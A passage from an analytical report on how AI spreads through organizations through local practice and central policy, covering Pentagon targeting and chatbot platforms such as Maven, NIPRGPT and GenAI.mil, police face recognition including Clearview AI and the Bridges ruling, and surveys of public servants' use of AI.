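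Headquarters had thus adopted a practice that was already widespread. The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* describes the order as locking in long-term use. Several of the usual signs of lock-in are present, including a regular budget, linked equipment and training. In February 2026, a National Guard major who leads a joint doctrine team was learning the system in a class in Arlington, Virginia, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

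The arrangement may not be final. In *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, Johansen and Kruck (2025) argue that the United States needs private companies' expertise but also wants control over what they make, and cannot maximize both. It has therefore kept moving between loose rules, strict rules, shared development and attempts to build its own capacity. Palantir's position could change again if officials decide they have given up too much control.

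### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves open

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Both versions require weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials normally must approve such a weapon before its formal development and again before its use in the field.

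The directive makes an exception for operator-supervised defensive systems that protect a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attacks and do not select people as targets. Phalanx had been in service for about thirty years when the Pentagon wrote that exception, so in this case central policy did start from an existing practice. But the Pentagon published the exception nine years before Bode and Watts described the norm as unspoken, so part of the norm was explicit, at least for the United States.

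Maven Smart System falls outside the definition because it proposes targets and a person decides. The 2026 order changed Maven's funding and management but not the directive's standard for weapons. In May 2026, Kahn and colleagues still cited the 2023 directive as the American policy for ensuring human oversight of the use of force.

American officials have defended "appropriate" as a deliberately flexible word, since the right amount of human judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. The flexibility makes sense because a ship's crew under missile attack has little time to deliberate, but it leaves units to decide much for themselves.

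Suppose two targeting cells use the same software. In one, an analyst checks each building the software highlights against a second source and writes a sentence explaining why it is a lawful target before an officer sees the request. In the other, the analyst clears highlighted buildings in batches, and the officer approves the list. People exercise judgment in both cells, and nobody can tell from the directive's phrase which cell exercises too little. Each cell still has to decide how long an analyst should look, whether one source is enough and whether to record rejected recommendations. New members will probably learn the answers from the colleagues they sit beside.

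The law of armed conflict applies to every strike, and higher commanders issue rules of engagement that can specify who may approve an attack, what risk to civilians is acceptable, and which checks are required. Within these limits, the targeting cell mostly decides how thoroughly to carry out the checks, which is difficult for higher commanders to inspect.

Bode recommends that states specify the human's role, such as keeping someone accountable, correcting the system's mistakes, stopping it in an emergency or slowing a decision down. These roles need different arrangements. Someone meant to accept responsibility needs the authority to refuse, while someone meant to catch errors also needs time and information from a source other than the system.

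### The strikes on Iran in 2026

In the American and Israeli war against Iran, Central Command reportedly relied on Maven Smart System to speed up its targeting. Kahn and colleagues, citing Manson's reporting for Bloomberg, write that information that used to take hours or days to reach senior commanders now reached them in minutes. They consider this a key part of how the United States could attack thousands of targets so quickly. The system had moved from exercises to a large war within six years of the first session in the basement.

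These accounts describe speed and volume, but not how many of the software's proposed targets people rejected or how long an analyst spent on each one. Without those figures, it is impossible to say whether the human check was careful or a formality. Fast strikes are consistent with either, because the software also saves time on tasks that don't involve judgment, such as finding the right image and passing a request to the next office.

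Outsiders can easily misjudge where humans exercise control over AI targeting, as reports on Israel's operations in Gaza show. Israeli forces used a system called Lavender to search databases of suspected fighters, and early reports said operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Bode cites these reports as part of her evidence that such software risks turning people into cogs. Kahn and colleagues think the detail about seconds was probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept under the established rules of engagement. If so, commanders made the important human decision before any operator saw a name, and inspecting the operator's screen would not have revealed it.

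### Do operators trust the machine too much?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's advice when it should be followed. Researchers have studied both tendencies in medicine and aviation but have run few experiments on soldiers.

Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point. The cadets had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had seven or ten seconds in each of ten rounds. They gave an answer, usually received advice from what the experimenters described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong. The experimenters also told the cadets whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still in training. The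 comparison group was 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. The cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was still in training, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

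Cadets rejected correct advice 44.4 per cent of the time and the public 45.1 per cent, far more often than either group accepted wrong advice. Some of these people may have been confident in their own answers, so the rates do not prove distrust of machines, but they are evidence against the idea that people will approve whatever the computer suggests.

The crew of the Vincennes ignored correct information about the airliner's altitude, but Aegis had not identified the plane as civilian. The Pentagon's investigation, which Bode and Watts cite, found that Aegis could not determine the type of aircraft and left that to human judgment. Kahn and colleagues mistakenly write that Aegis made the correct identification and the crew rejected it, and they give the case as an example of aversion.

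The experiment probably understates the danger in a targeting cell. The cadets formed their own opinion before they saw the advice, whereas Maven highlights an image before the analyst reviews it. The advice was also unreliable enough to keep people alert. An earlier review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more errors of this kind when a machine is almost always right, because they stop checking. A system that has worked well for months in exercises could therefore be riskier in this respect than a mediocre one. The experiment also did not test whether people overlook something because the machine gave no warning.

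The cadets' better results may come from their training, although the comparison cannot prove it. They already knew more about AI than the public sample, and they took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common. If training is the reason, the norms that instructors and units teach could make people more careful just as easily as less careful. Kahn and colleagues add that even unbiased operators would make mistakes if their standard procedures called for trusting an algorithm more than its accuracy warranted. The Patriot crews of 2003 had been taught to trust their system too much.

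## Chatbots in the US armed forces

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the US armed forces had no instructors who could teach people how far to trust it, and no rules written for it. In September 2023 the Navy's chief information officer advised against using commercial chatbots for operational work until the Navy had decided what security they needed. Later that month the Space Force told its people to stop using web-based chatbots on government computers until it approved some. The Defense Department had only just set up a task force to study the subject. None of this helped people who had background papers to write, and in 2024 subunits of two services offered chatbots of their own.

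### Two home-made chatbots

In June 2024, the Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT, a chatbot named after the military's unclassified network, NIPR. Leaders wanted to give troops an approved tool so that they would not put sensitive data into unapproved ones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. The laboratory presented it as an experiment that would cost units nothing extra. Chandra Donelson, the Air Force's acting chief data and AI officer, said in the laboratory's *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT* that users' insight would "inform future policy, acquisition and investment solutions". Headquarters thus planned to learn from the first users before it wrote its rules.

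More than 80,000 people in the Air Force and Space Force tried NIPRGPT within three months. By the end of 2025, 700,000 people across the Defense Department had used it.

The Army's AI Integration Center began prototyping CamoGPT in 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out* (2026). Its small team trained no models. The technical lead explained in the U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence* that the team hosted open-source models from companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral. The team hoped to turn CamoGPT into a programme of record and wanted a model that would recognize Army acronyms. Thousands of people reportedly used CamoGPT every day for answers that drew on Army doctrine and training materials.

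Both chatbots accepted controlled unclassified information, which is government material that is sensitive but not secret, and CamoGPT also handled some classified information. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) barred classified and export-controlled data, personal information and health records. It made users responsible for checking whether answers were true and asked them to consider whether harmless details might together reveal something sensitive. That judgment is about as hard as the risk assessment that the Victorian department left to its child protection teams. Unlike the Victorian department, the Air Force could find out what people had typed, because it logged and audited every session.

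The tools soon spread beyond the services that had made them. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Guide to USCG-Authorized Generative AI Tools* listed NIPRGPT and CamoGPT alongside DHSChat, the chatbot of its parent department, Homeland Security. Staff could put personal information into DHSChat but not into NIPRGPT.

### The Army blocks NIPRGPT

On 7 March 2025 the Center for Army Lessons Learned, which collects and passes on soldiers' experience, published an article on how to use both chatbots in military planning (Pharathikoune 2025, *Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT*). In April another part of the Army blocked NIPRGPT on Army networks.

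In Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025), Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said the first government chatbots had been "great for training", but he was not comfortable with their security when people used them to process personal information or, in a couple of cases, sensitive contract data. By July 2025 at the latest, the Air Force's published rules barred personal information from NIPRGPT. Either some users had ignored the rule, or the Air Force stated it explicitly only after the Army had complained.

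Garciga said the block was not a criticism of the people who built these tools. Another Army official, Gabriel Chiulli, told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*, that the aim was to create a governance framework for everyday AI use. The Army blocked the Air Force's in-house chatbot but kept its own, CamoGPT, perhaps because of rivalry between the services or because the Army could inspect and control it.

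In May 2025 the Army opened its replacement, the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace. A large language model (LLM) is the kind of AI behind a chatbot. The workspace ran on Ask Sage, a commercial platform that gives access to models from several companies. The chatbot generated the launch announcement, the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025). CamoGPT then became a research project again. An Army spokesperson told DefenseScoop that CamoGPT had "gained traction in the absence of an enterprise AI platform solution", which fairly describes how a local practice fills a gap in policy.

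Garciga also signed a policy that applied public records law to work done with AI. According to an unofficial copy, *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (U.S. Army, 2025) requires people to write prompts that do not expose sensitive information.

In June the supplier, Ask Sage (2025), announced a $10 million first-year agreement with the Army and the Pentagon's central AI office. It would give the same platform to the regional commands, the Joint Staff and the defense secretary's office. For six months the Army's choice looked as though it might become the department-wide standard.

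### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 to all of its roughly three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. At first it offered only Google's Gemini. The Air Force had planned to keep NIPRGPT running into 2026, but then decided to close it on 31 December, when its contract ended.

DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reports that users had three weeks to move off the platform. Their chat histories and workspaces would disappear, and their uploaded files would not transfer. The Air Force provided no export tool and told anyone whose important material existed only in NIPRGPT to export or recreate it themselves. Its data and AI office acknowledged in a memo that GenAI.mil "may not meet every specific need". Users who had stored documents and built workspaces in NIPRGPT lost the most.

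The other services made different choices, as DefenseScoop reported in January 2026.

| Tool | Owner | After GenAI.mil opened |
|---|---|---|
| NIPRGPT | Air Force | Closed within three weeks |
| CamoGPT | Army | Stayed open for research and for testing AI agents |
| Army Enterprise LLM Workspace | Army | Stayed open to the whole service, with more than 23 models |
| Older products | Marine Corps | The Marines began to move away from them |
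| Ask Hamilton | Coast Guard | The Coast Guard kept developing it alongside GenAI.mil |

Air & Space Forces Magazine went too far when it called GenAI.mil the only approved platform, since the Army was still offering its own.

GenAI.mil had passed a million users by the time the Pentagon announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would join it. By early July it had almost 1.7 million, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). The September figures conflict. On September 22, James Mazol, a senior research official, still gave the total as 1.7 million, about half a million of whom seemed to use it almost daily, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed that figure to the Pentagon's top AI officer. Mazol was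 probably using the July total.

Mazol also said that only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office in January 2025. That matches the number who tried NIPRGPT in its first three months, in the summer of 2024, so it too was probably out of date. Compared with the Air Force's count of 700,000, it makes the central platform's growth look larger and the local tools' contribution smaller. But the 700,000 include people who tried NIPRGPT once and never returned.

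### What headquarters decided

With GenAI.mil, a clerk no longer needed to belong to a unit with an enterprising laboratory, or get permission to borrow another service's tool, to use a chatbot. All the platform's models are cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest level for sensitive unclassified data, and Mazol said they would also be available on the secret and top secret networks.

The choice of supplier also moved to the top of the Pentagon, as a dispute over Anthropic's Claude showed. Officials had said that Claude would join GenAI.mil. Anthropic wanted contract terms to stop the Pentagon from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use for lawful purposes. The Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems.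 Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that a federal judge ruled the designation "illegal and baseless" in late August 2026. NIPRGPT had reportedly offered Claude, but its users' opinions of the model do not seem to have played any part in the dispute. On 31 August the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT, after months of security testing, and xAI's Grok, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

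### What it left to the units

An officer who asks GenAI.mil to summarize a 60-page maintenance report still has to decide whether to read the report and whether to tell the colonel that a chatbot wrote the summary. After a few months, the officer may also wonder whether producing these summaries requires an officer.

Central rules cover only part of how the US armed forces use chatbots. The Army's policy deals with records and privacy. The Air Force's instructions for NIPRGPT told users to check its answers, but not how thoroughly, and had no rule about telling readers that AI was used. The announcements of ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil mostly describe features. Unless a commander has set a local rule, an office will likely follow its usual habits in checking answers.

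Senior officials have influenced, by example and encouragement, which tasks people give to chatbots. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, quotes the advice "Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can". Congress relies on such reports to supervise the department, so it matters whether somebody has checked them, and "the best you can" is a vague standard. The episode also complicates the idea that norms rise from subunits, because people near the top promoted the practice informally and staff offices further down had to work out how to do it properly.

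The platform also gives headquarters a way to learn unit routines and spread them. A GenAI.mil Task Force led by two captains, one from the Army and one from the Air Force, places technical experts inside units to streamline their work. In *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*, Collins (2026) names the 82nd Airborne Division and the 18th Airborne Corps among these units. Their exercises had earlier shaped the use of Maven Smart System. Collins also writes that the Pentagon mandated GenAI.mil, so some users may have logged in because they had to.

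By April 2026 staff had used the platform to build 100,000 agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. ChatGPT users can make custom versions of the chatbot for repeated jobs such as filling in travel forms. The Grok version has "reusable playbooks that capture and scale institutional knowledge", according to the official release quoted in the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

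A routine in this form is much easier to copy than the Victorian habit of showing a colleague at a desk. It is also harder to give up, because a unit may have to rebuild its agents if the Pentagon drops the company whose model they use. A Pentagon official told Vincent that the department wants to prevent "vendor lock". Having three suppliers on one platform helps, but only for work that people can move between them.

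A shortage of computing power may lead headquarters to take a larger part in deciding which tasks units use chatbots for. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the department did not have enough capacity and needed to match the size of a model to the job (Harper). If the department has to ration capacity, someone will have to rank the units' uses, and a commander's view of what a chatbot is good for would no longer be enough.

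### Approved and shadow routes

*AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) describes four routes by which AI reaches military users. The first is an official programme with senior backing, such as Project Maven. The second is experimentation during exercises. The third is "shadow" adoption, when a unit takes up commercial or open-source tools without formal purchasing. The fourth is rapid updating of an approved system during a war, as Ukraine did with Delta, which combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors.

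GenAI.mil is a clear example of official adoption, and a soldier who pastes notes into a chatbot on a private phone is an example of shadow use. NIPRGPT falls between the two because a laboratory released it with a formal security authorization and the Air Force's support, but before the Defense Department had decided that it wanted a chatbot for everyone.

Kreps's shadow category also covers both unapproved tools and unapproved methods. One of her examples is an American soldier who paired a reconnaissance drone with a small attack drone to improve targeting during an exercise in the Pacific. No directive or training covered the tactic, but she does not suggest that anyone had forbidden the drones. With chatbots, a good central platform removes most of the reason to use unapproved tools, but people can still invent unapproved methods on it. For example, a sergeant could build an agent on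 GenAI.mil to sort leave requests. The software would be approved, but anyone responsible for oversight might not have reviewed how the agent sorts the requests.

She worries most that units will act differently on the same information. She imagines two allied teams with the same surveillance feed, one of which fires on the system's recommendation while the other waits for human review. She also points to Ukraine, where soldiers coordinated over WhatsApp and Telegram because the apps were convenient. In September 2024 the government banned Telegram on state-issued devices, warning that Russian forces could use it to track movements and adjust missile strikes.

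She recommends supplying approved tools for common tasks, which the Air Force had tried with NIPRGPT more than a year earlier. She also wants units to report shadow use, and every AI recommendation to carry a record of the model version and supporting evidence. Her most useful idea for office chatbots is to give several units identical inputs in an exercise and compare what they do, which would reveal local norms that don't show up in usage counts. For example, a commander could give ten staffs the same maintenance report and a chatbot summary of it with a few planted errors, then see which staffs caught them.

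### Do entrenched norms block adoption?

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, is more pessimistic about how fast the military can change. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, lists eight kinds of barrier, including cultural inertia, bureaucratic process and the difficulty of fitting new systems into units with decades of settled doctrine and procedure. His case study is autonomous drones, and he draws on interviews and his own service.

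His best example is the Army's attempt to pair helicopters with drones. In Iraq in 2006 a task force combined the two flexibly, and the colonel in charge said that success rates rose from 80 per cent to as much as 95. From 2014 the Army paired Apache attack helicopters with the Shadow, an ageing surveillance drone that could not fly in the wind and rain an Apache could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed. In 2024, months after announcing the end of the pairing, the Army was still publishing papers praising it, and it kept the pairing until 2025.

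Steckler concludes that the military adds new systems to its old ways of working and, once committed to a change, refuses to adjust. He expects software-only AI to be easier to spread but to meet the same inertia.

The military's experience with chatbots is only weak evidence against Steckler. GenAI.mil reached a million users in about two months, and the Air Force dropped NIPRGPT after a year and a half without much hesitation. But NIPRGPT had no fleet of aircraft attached to it and, as far as anyone has reported, no one's promotion depended on it. Chatbots also spread easily because they leave the surrounding procedure alone. A staff officer who drafts a memo with Gemini still sends it in the same format to the same people for signature. Steckler would call that bolting on. He cites the Pentagon's own AI strategy, which demands reinventing work and not just adding AI to existing workflows.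 A better test would be a proposal to let an agent approve routine supply requests without an officer's signature.

Some of the barriers Steckler lists are refusals, which are also local norms. The units that left their Shadows at home were overruling headquarters, apparently with good reason. In 2024, during fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI-based software update because of doubts about using it in combat. Steckler blames the captain's distrust on a lack of doctrine and training, but he argues for keeping proper testing and human authority over the use of force. A study of only early adopters would miss captains like this one, whose caution may also spread to other crews.

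### What survived of the local tools

NIPRGPT did not meet two of the five conditions that help a local practice survive a central policy. Headquarters had a substitute once GenAI.mil opened, and powerful outsiders objected to NIPRGPT. The Army had cut off access to it, and some AI companies complained that the Air Force was wasting money on a tool it could have bought. CamoGPT kept a smaller role because the Army still wanted somewhere to test agents. The Center for Army Lessons Learned had published guidance for both chatbots, but guidance written for a particular chatbot is of little use after that chatbot is gone.

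The habit of drafting with a chatbot did better because it sped up paperwork that senior people already wanted done and did not depend on any one tool. But ChatGPT had made the habit common everywhere, so little of its success was due to the local tools.

It is harder to say whether the services' own chatbots shaped the central policy. An Air Force spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the lessons of NIPRGPT were "foundational" for later requirements, guardrails and governance. A spokesperson would be expected to praise a project the service was closing, and the statement did not identify any particular rule. GenAI.mil accepts the same kind of data as NIPRGPT did, but so did the Army's Workspace. The Pentagon would probably have bought commercial chatbots for everyone anyway, because its leaders wanted an "AI-first" force and the companies were eager to sell.

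The local tools probably had more effect on the people who used them. When GenAI.mil opened, hundreds of thousands of its new users had already tried a chatbot at work and formed some idea of how closely to check its answers. They brought those ideas to GenAI.mil, although the Air Force did not move their files there.

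## AI in civilian government agencies and police forces

The Air Force could audit what people typed into NIPRGPT because it ran the chatbot, but American police chiefs had no comparable way to see how their officers used Clearview AI. This face recognition service compares a photograph with more than 3 billion pictures that the company copied from sites such as Facebook and Instagram without permission. From summer 2019 to February 2020, any officer could open a free trial account without asking a superior.

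### Officers try Clearview AI

In April 2021 BuzzFeed News published an investigation based on data from an unnamed source about searches run with Clearview's software between 2018 and February 2020. The reporters counted more than 7,000 users at nearly 2,000 public bodies, and listed 1,803 agencies whose staff had run almost 340,000 searches. They filed more than 140 public records requests and contacted every agency in the data. Of the listed agencies, 337 confirmed that employees had tested or used the software, 210 denied it and 1,159 did not reply. Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed the data.

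The total number of Clearview searches overstates police work, since it includes trade show demonstrations and officers looking up colleagues. Agencies' denials are also weak evidence, because 69 agencies first denied using the software and then discovered that their staff had used it. A police captain in Chula Vista, California, insisted that officers couldn't sign up on their own, but a closer check found that a few had done so in 2019 to investigate threats against schools. Officials at 34 public bodies told the reporters that employees had used Clearview without approval.

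Clearview sold its software the way many office software companies do. It gave individual officers free trials, told them to "run wild" and hoped they would persuade their departments to pay. Clearview was therefore partly responsible for the gap in guidance, because it bypassed the people who would normally have decided whether to buy.

Some habits spread between agencies. A crime analyst in Leawood, Kansas, tried Clearview on a peer's recommendation and found that a detective in the same department was already using it. In November 2019 an officer in Springfield, Illinois, asked one in Gainesville, Florida, whether reports should name Clearview or stay vague. The Gainesville officer replied that a report could refer to "investigative techniques" but that naming the software would not be wrong either. The officers were settling by email what a defendant would learn about an identification,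 though one exchange cannot show how common this was.

Agencies responded in very different ways once their leaders knew.

| Agency | What staff had done | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles police | More than 25 people ran nearly 475 unauthorized searches | The department banned commercial face recognition in November 2020 |
| Washington National Guard counterdrug centre | An instructor put Clearview into a course for police officers | The Guard removed it and began reviewing all its training |
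| Alameda police, California | Officers kept searching after the city banned the technology in December 2019 | City officials opened an investigation |
| Utah Department of Public Safety | Staff tested the software | The department turned it down and worked on a state law |
| US Immigration and Customs Enforcement | Staff ran more than 8,000 searches | The agency signed a $224,000 contract in August 2020 |

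In Los Angeles the local practice clearly caused the ban, although only after a reporter asked about it. Utah offers the best evidence that a trial influenced a wider rule. The department that had tested Clearview helped state leaders with a bill that requires a written request for each search, limits searches to felonies and life-or-death situations, and forbids state agencies to accept free trials, which is how Clearview had reached officers. The immigration agency instead bought the product after a period of heavy use, but that sequence doesn't prove that the users brought about the contract.

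Many trials ended without producing any rules. Police in Fort Wayne, Indiana, paid $4,000 for a year and rarely got a match because the quality of ordinary security footage was too poor. Most departments had no linked equipment or trained specialists that would have made stopping expensive, though the course in Washington might have changed that.

After March 2020, Clearview changed its terms to require a superior's approval and an administrator to monitor use. A year later, it began telling officers to enter a case number before each search. A company's sign-up terms can apply to users in every state at once, unlike rules set by a police chief or state legislature.

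### South Wales Police and the "who" and "where" questions

Live face recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist. South Wales Police used one such system, AFR Locate, openly on about 50 occasions between May 2017 and April 2019, and may have scanned 500,000 faces. Unlike many American chiefs, the force's leaders knew about the pilot, so the subunit here is the whole police force, which was experimenting before detailed national rules existed.

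Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near South Wales Police's facial recognition cameras on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition the following March. He sued, lost in 2019, and then won on three of his five grounds in the Court of Appeal in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020). His main ground was Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets a public authority interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law". The judges accepted that a police force's published policies can count as law for this purpose if they limit officers' discretion.

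The Court of Appeal found too much discretion on two points, which it called the "who question" and the "where question". On the "who question", the force's privacy assessment listed people wanted on suspicion of an offence or on a warrant, vulnerable people, and "other persons where intelligence is required". The court held that the last category could cover anyone of interest to the police. A later assessment left that category out. The operating procedure capped each watchlist at 2,000 images because of "contract restrictions", so the supplier's contract limited the length of the list more firmly than any force policy limited who could be on it.

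On the second point, the lawyer for South Wales Police could produce almost nothing. One document explained that the force had used the technology at every type of event, from concerts and sports matches to indoor arenas, because it was testing it. The force offered this description of its local practice as a policy, but the judges objected that it set no requirement.

Bridges also won because the force had assumed in its data protection assessment that the cameras did not infringe Article 8, and because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges noted that there was no clear evidence of such bias. They rejected his argument that the two deployments were disproportionate, since the potential benefits were great and the effect on him was minor.

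The pilot's software almost instantly deleted the face data of anyone who did not match, without a person seeing it. The judges called this crucial and hoped future rules would require it instead of just describing it. They refused to write the rules themselves and left open whether these should be national or local.

### British national policy after Bridges

The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, issued national guidance on live facial recognition on 22 March 2022 (*Live facial recognition*, 2022). The College's *Live facial recognition technology guidance published* describes guidance developed in the light of Bridges to address the problems the judges had identified. The South Wales pilot therefore influenced national policy, but mostly through its defects and because someone sued.

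Under the College of Policing's national guidance, *Watchlist*, a force's watchlists should contain only the categories of image set out in its own policy documents. A force could still keep much of its discretion over whom to look for, as long as it wrote the categories down and applied them.

London's Metropolitan Police adopted a more detailed policy in September 2024. It allows live face recognition at crime or missing-person hotspots, during security operations such as those at major events, and in places where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be. Seven months earlier, near London Bridge, the system had matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints.

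Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the new policy in the High Court and lost in April 2026. The judges found in *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026) that the policy had clear rules on the points where the South Wales documents had failed. One dispute was over the phrase "operational experience", which the policy uses in defining crime hotspots. The claimants thought it let officers follow their instincts. The judges read it as the evidence-based experience of the whole force, to be used alongside crime data and intelligence, and thought the public would expect the police to use it. On that reading, a lawful rule can draw on what a force has learned from its past work, which gives forces that start early an advantage.

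The ruling covers less than its headlines suggested because the claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or breached equality law. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) considers that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. On the day of the judgment, Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the claimants were set to appeal.

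After a consultation that ran from December 2025 to February 2026, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) set out government plans on 4 November for a dedicated law that would set specific powers and duties and create a new independent oversight body. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that this body could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules, and that a new code of practice will bind every force. Police would be able to use face recognition only when they believe that wanted people could be in the area. The Bridges judges had given a similar condition as an example of what the South Wales policy lacked. Their judgment may have influenced the plans, but the Home Office credits the public consultation.

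The government spent £11 million to triple the number of face recognition vans before Parliament had voted on a law covering their use. The Metropolitan Police also tried fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026 and made 173 arrests. It reported that crime there fell 10.5 per cent from the previous year, but without a comparison area nobody can say how much of the fall the cameras caused. By the time Parliament votes, forces will have vans, trained crews and arrest figures to defend. Much of that commitment came from ministers rather than the first force to experiment.

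William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he reported on 17 November that the police forces he had recently watched worked in different ways. He asked what tests of necessity and proportionality the law would contain, and how national operating standards would emerge. Ministers had not yet put before Parliament the Police Reform Bill, which will contain the framework.

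Central purchasing may reduce the differences between forces sooner than legal definitions do. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), which opened on 25 November, the government has complained of patchy adoption of technology and wants a new National Police Service to buy it for all forces. Forces would then start with the same equipment, though a superintendent would still decide where to deploy it.

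### How many public servants have clear guidance?

The use of office chatbots is harder to observe than the use of a camera van, so much of the evidence about it comes from surveys. The largest recent one is the Public Sector AI Adoption Index, published in February 2026. According to ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026), the research firm Public First surveyed 3,335 public servants in ten countries, including the United States, Britain, India and Brazil. Google, which sells AI to governments, sponsored the work.

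Public First found that 74 per cent of public servants now use AI and that most of them started within the past year. Only 18 per cent thought their government used it very effectively. In countries with clear guidance and backing for AI, 91 per cent felt confident. That figure is the share who felt confident in those countries, not the share of public servants who have clear rules. It also doesn't prove that guidance creates confidence, since governments whose staff already use AI well may find guidance easier to write.

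France, Germany and Britain have been slower to supply AI tools, which Euronews (2026) attributes to a cautious approach that has left many public servants without access. Central caution doesn't necessarily make staff cautious. *Shadow AI Crisis*, from the data security company Kiteworks, cites figures showing that in workplaces without approved tools, 64 per cent of public servants use personal logins for work and 70 per cent use AI without their manager's knowledge.

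Butler (2026), writing for Thomson Reuters in July, gives a much lower figure of 27 per cent for government professionals using AI tools that their organization has not approved. Both results can be right because the higher figures describe only people without an approved tool, while Butler's covers government professionals in general, many of whom have one. People may also disagree about whether a tool that nobody has mentioned counts as unapproved.

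European Commission researchers Boucher, Tangi and colleagues also surveyed public sector managers, in seven EU countries, and argue in *GenAI in the shadows* that employees' own use of generative AI can bypass the organization entirely. But managers can only report the use they know about, and 70 per cent of the staff in Kiteworks' figures say their manager doesn't know about theirs. Staff also have reasons to keep quiet, as they did in the Victorian child protection unit.

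An earlier Hoover Institution survey found that a quarter of civil servants used generative AI for work and about one in six used it weekly. Its author, Oliver Giesecke, expected that organizations would soon need policies and training.

These surveys show that many people are in the situation where Lipsky would expect them to invent their own routines. They provide much less evidence on whether those routines have become norms. Testing that would require asking people what their colleagues consider acceptable and comparing answers within the same office.

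### Federal agencies and the White House

A US government department oversees its own offices but is itself a subunit under the White House. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, writes rules for the whole executive branch. In *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined how 12 agencies handled generative AI.

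Most US federal agencies must list their AI uses every year, though the Defense Department is exempt. Across 11 agencies, the lists grew from 571 uses in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. About 61 per cent of the generative AI uses were for internal work such as writing, searching and summarizing, and more than half were still being planned, bought or developed.

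The lists have kept growing. The budget office's 2025 inventory has 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that only 1,818 of them were in operation or on trial. Changes in reporting rules can also affect the totals. The Energy Department and NASA reported fewer uses in 2024 partly because the guidance had clarified what counted as research.

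Some inventory entries look like the work of small teams. AskOEDI, for example, lets people query a single collection of public energy data. But an inventory lists projects that an agency has recognized, usually with a name and a purpose, so it is unlikely to include an employee's habit of pasting meeting notes into a chatbot.

The order in which the rules appeared is clearer.

| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
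| October 2023 | The Department of Homeland Security issues its own policy on commercial generative AI |
| March 2024 | OMB issues a memo on AI governance, innovation and risk |
| July 2024 | The Defense Department issues a memo on generative AI |
| September 2024 | OMB issues a memo on buying AI |
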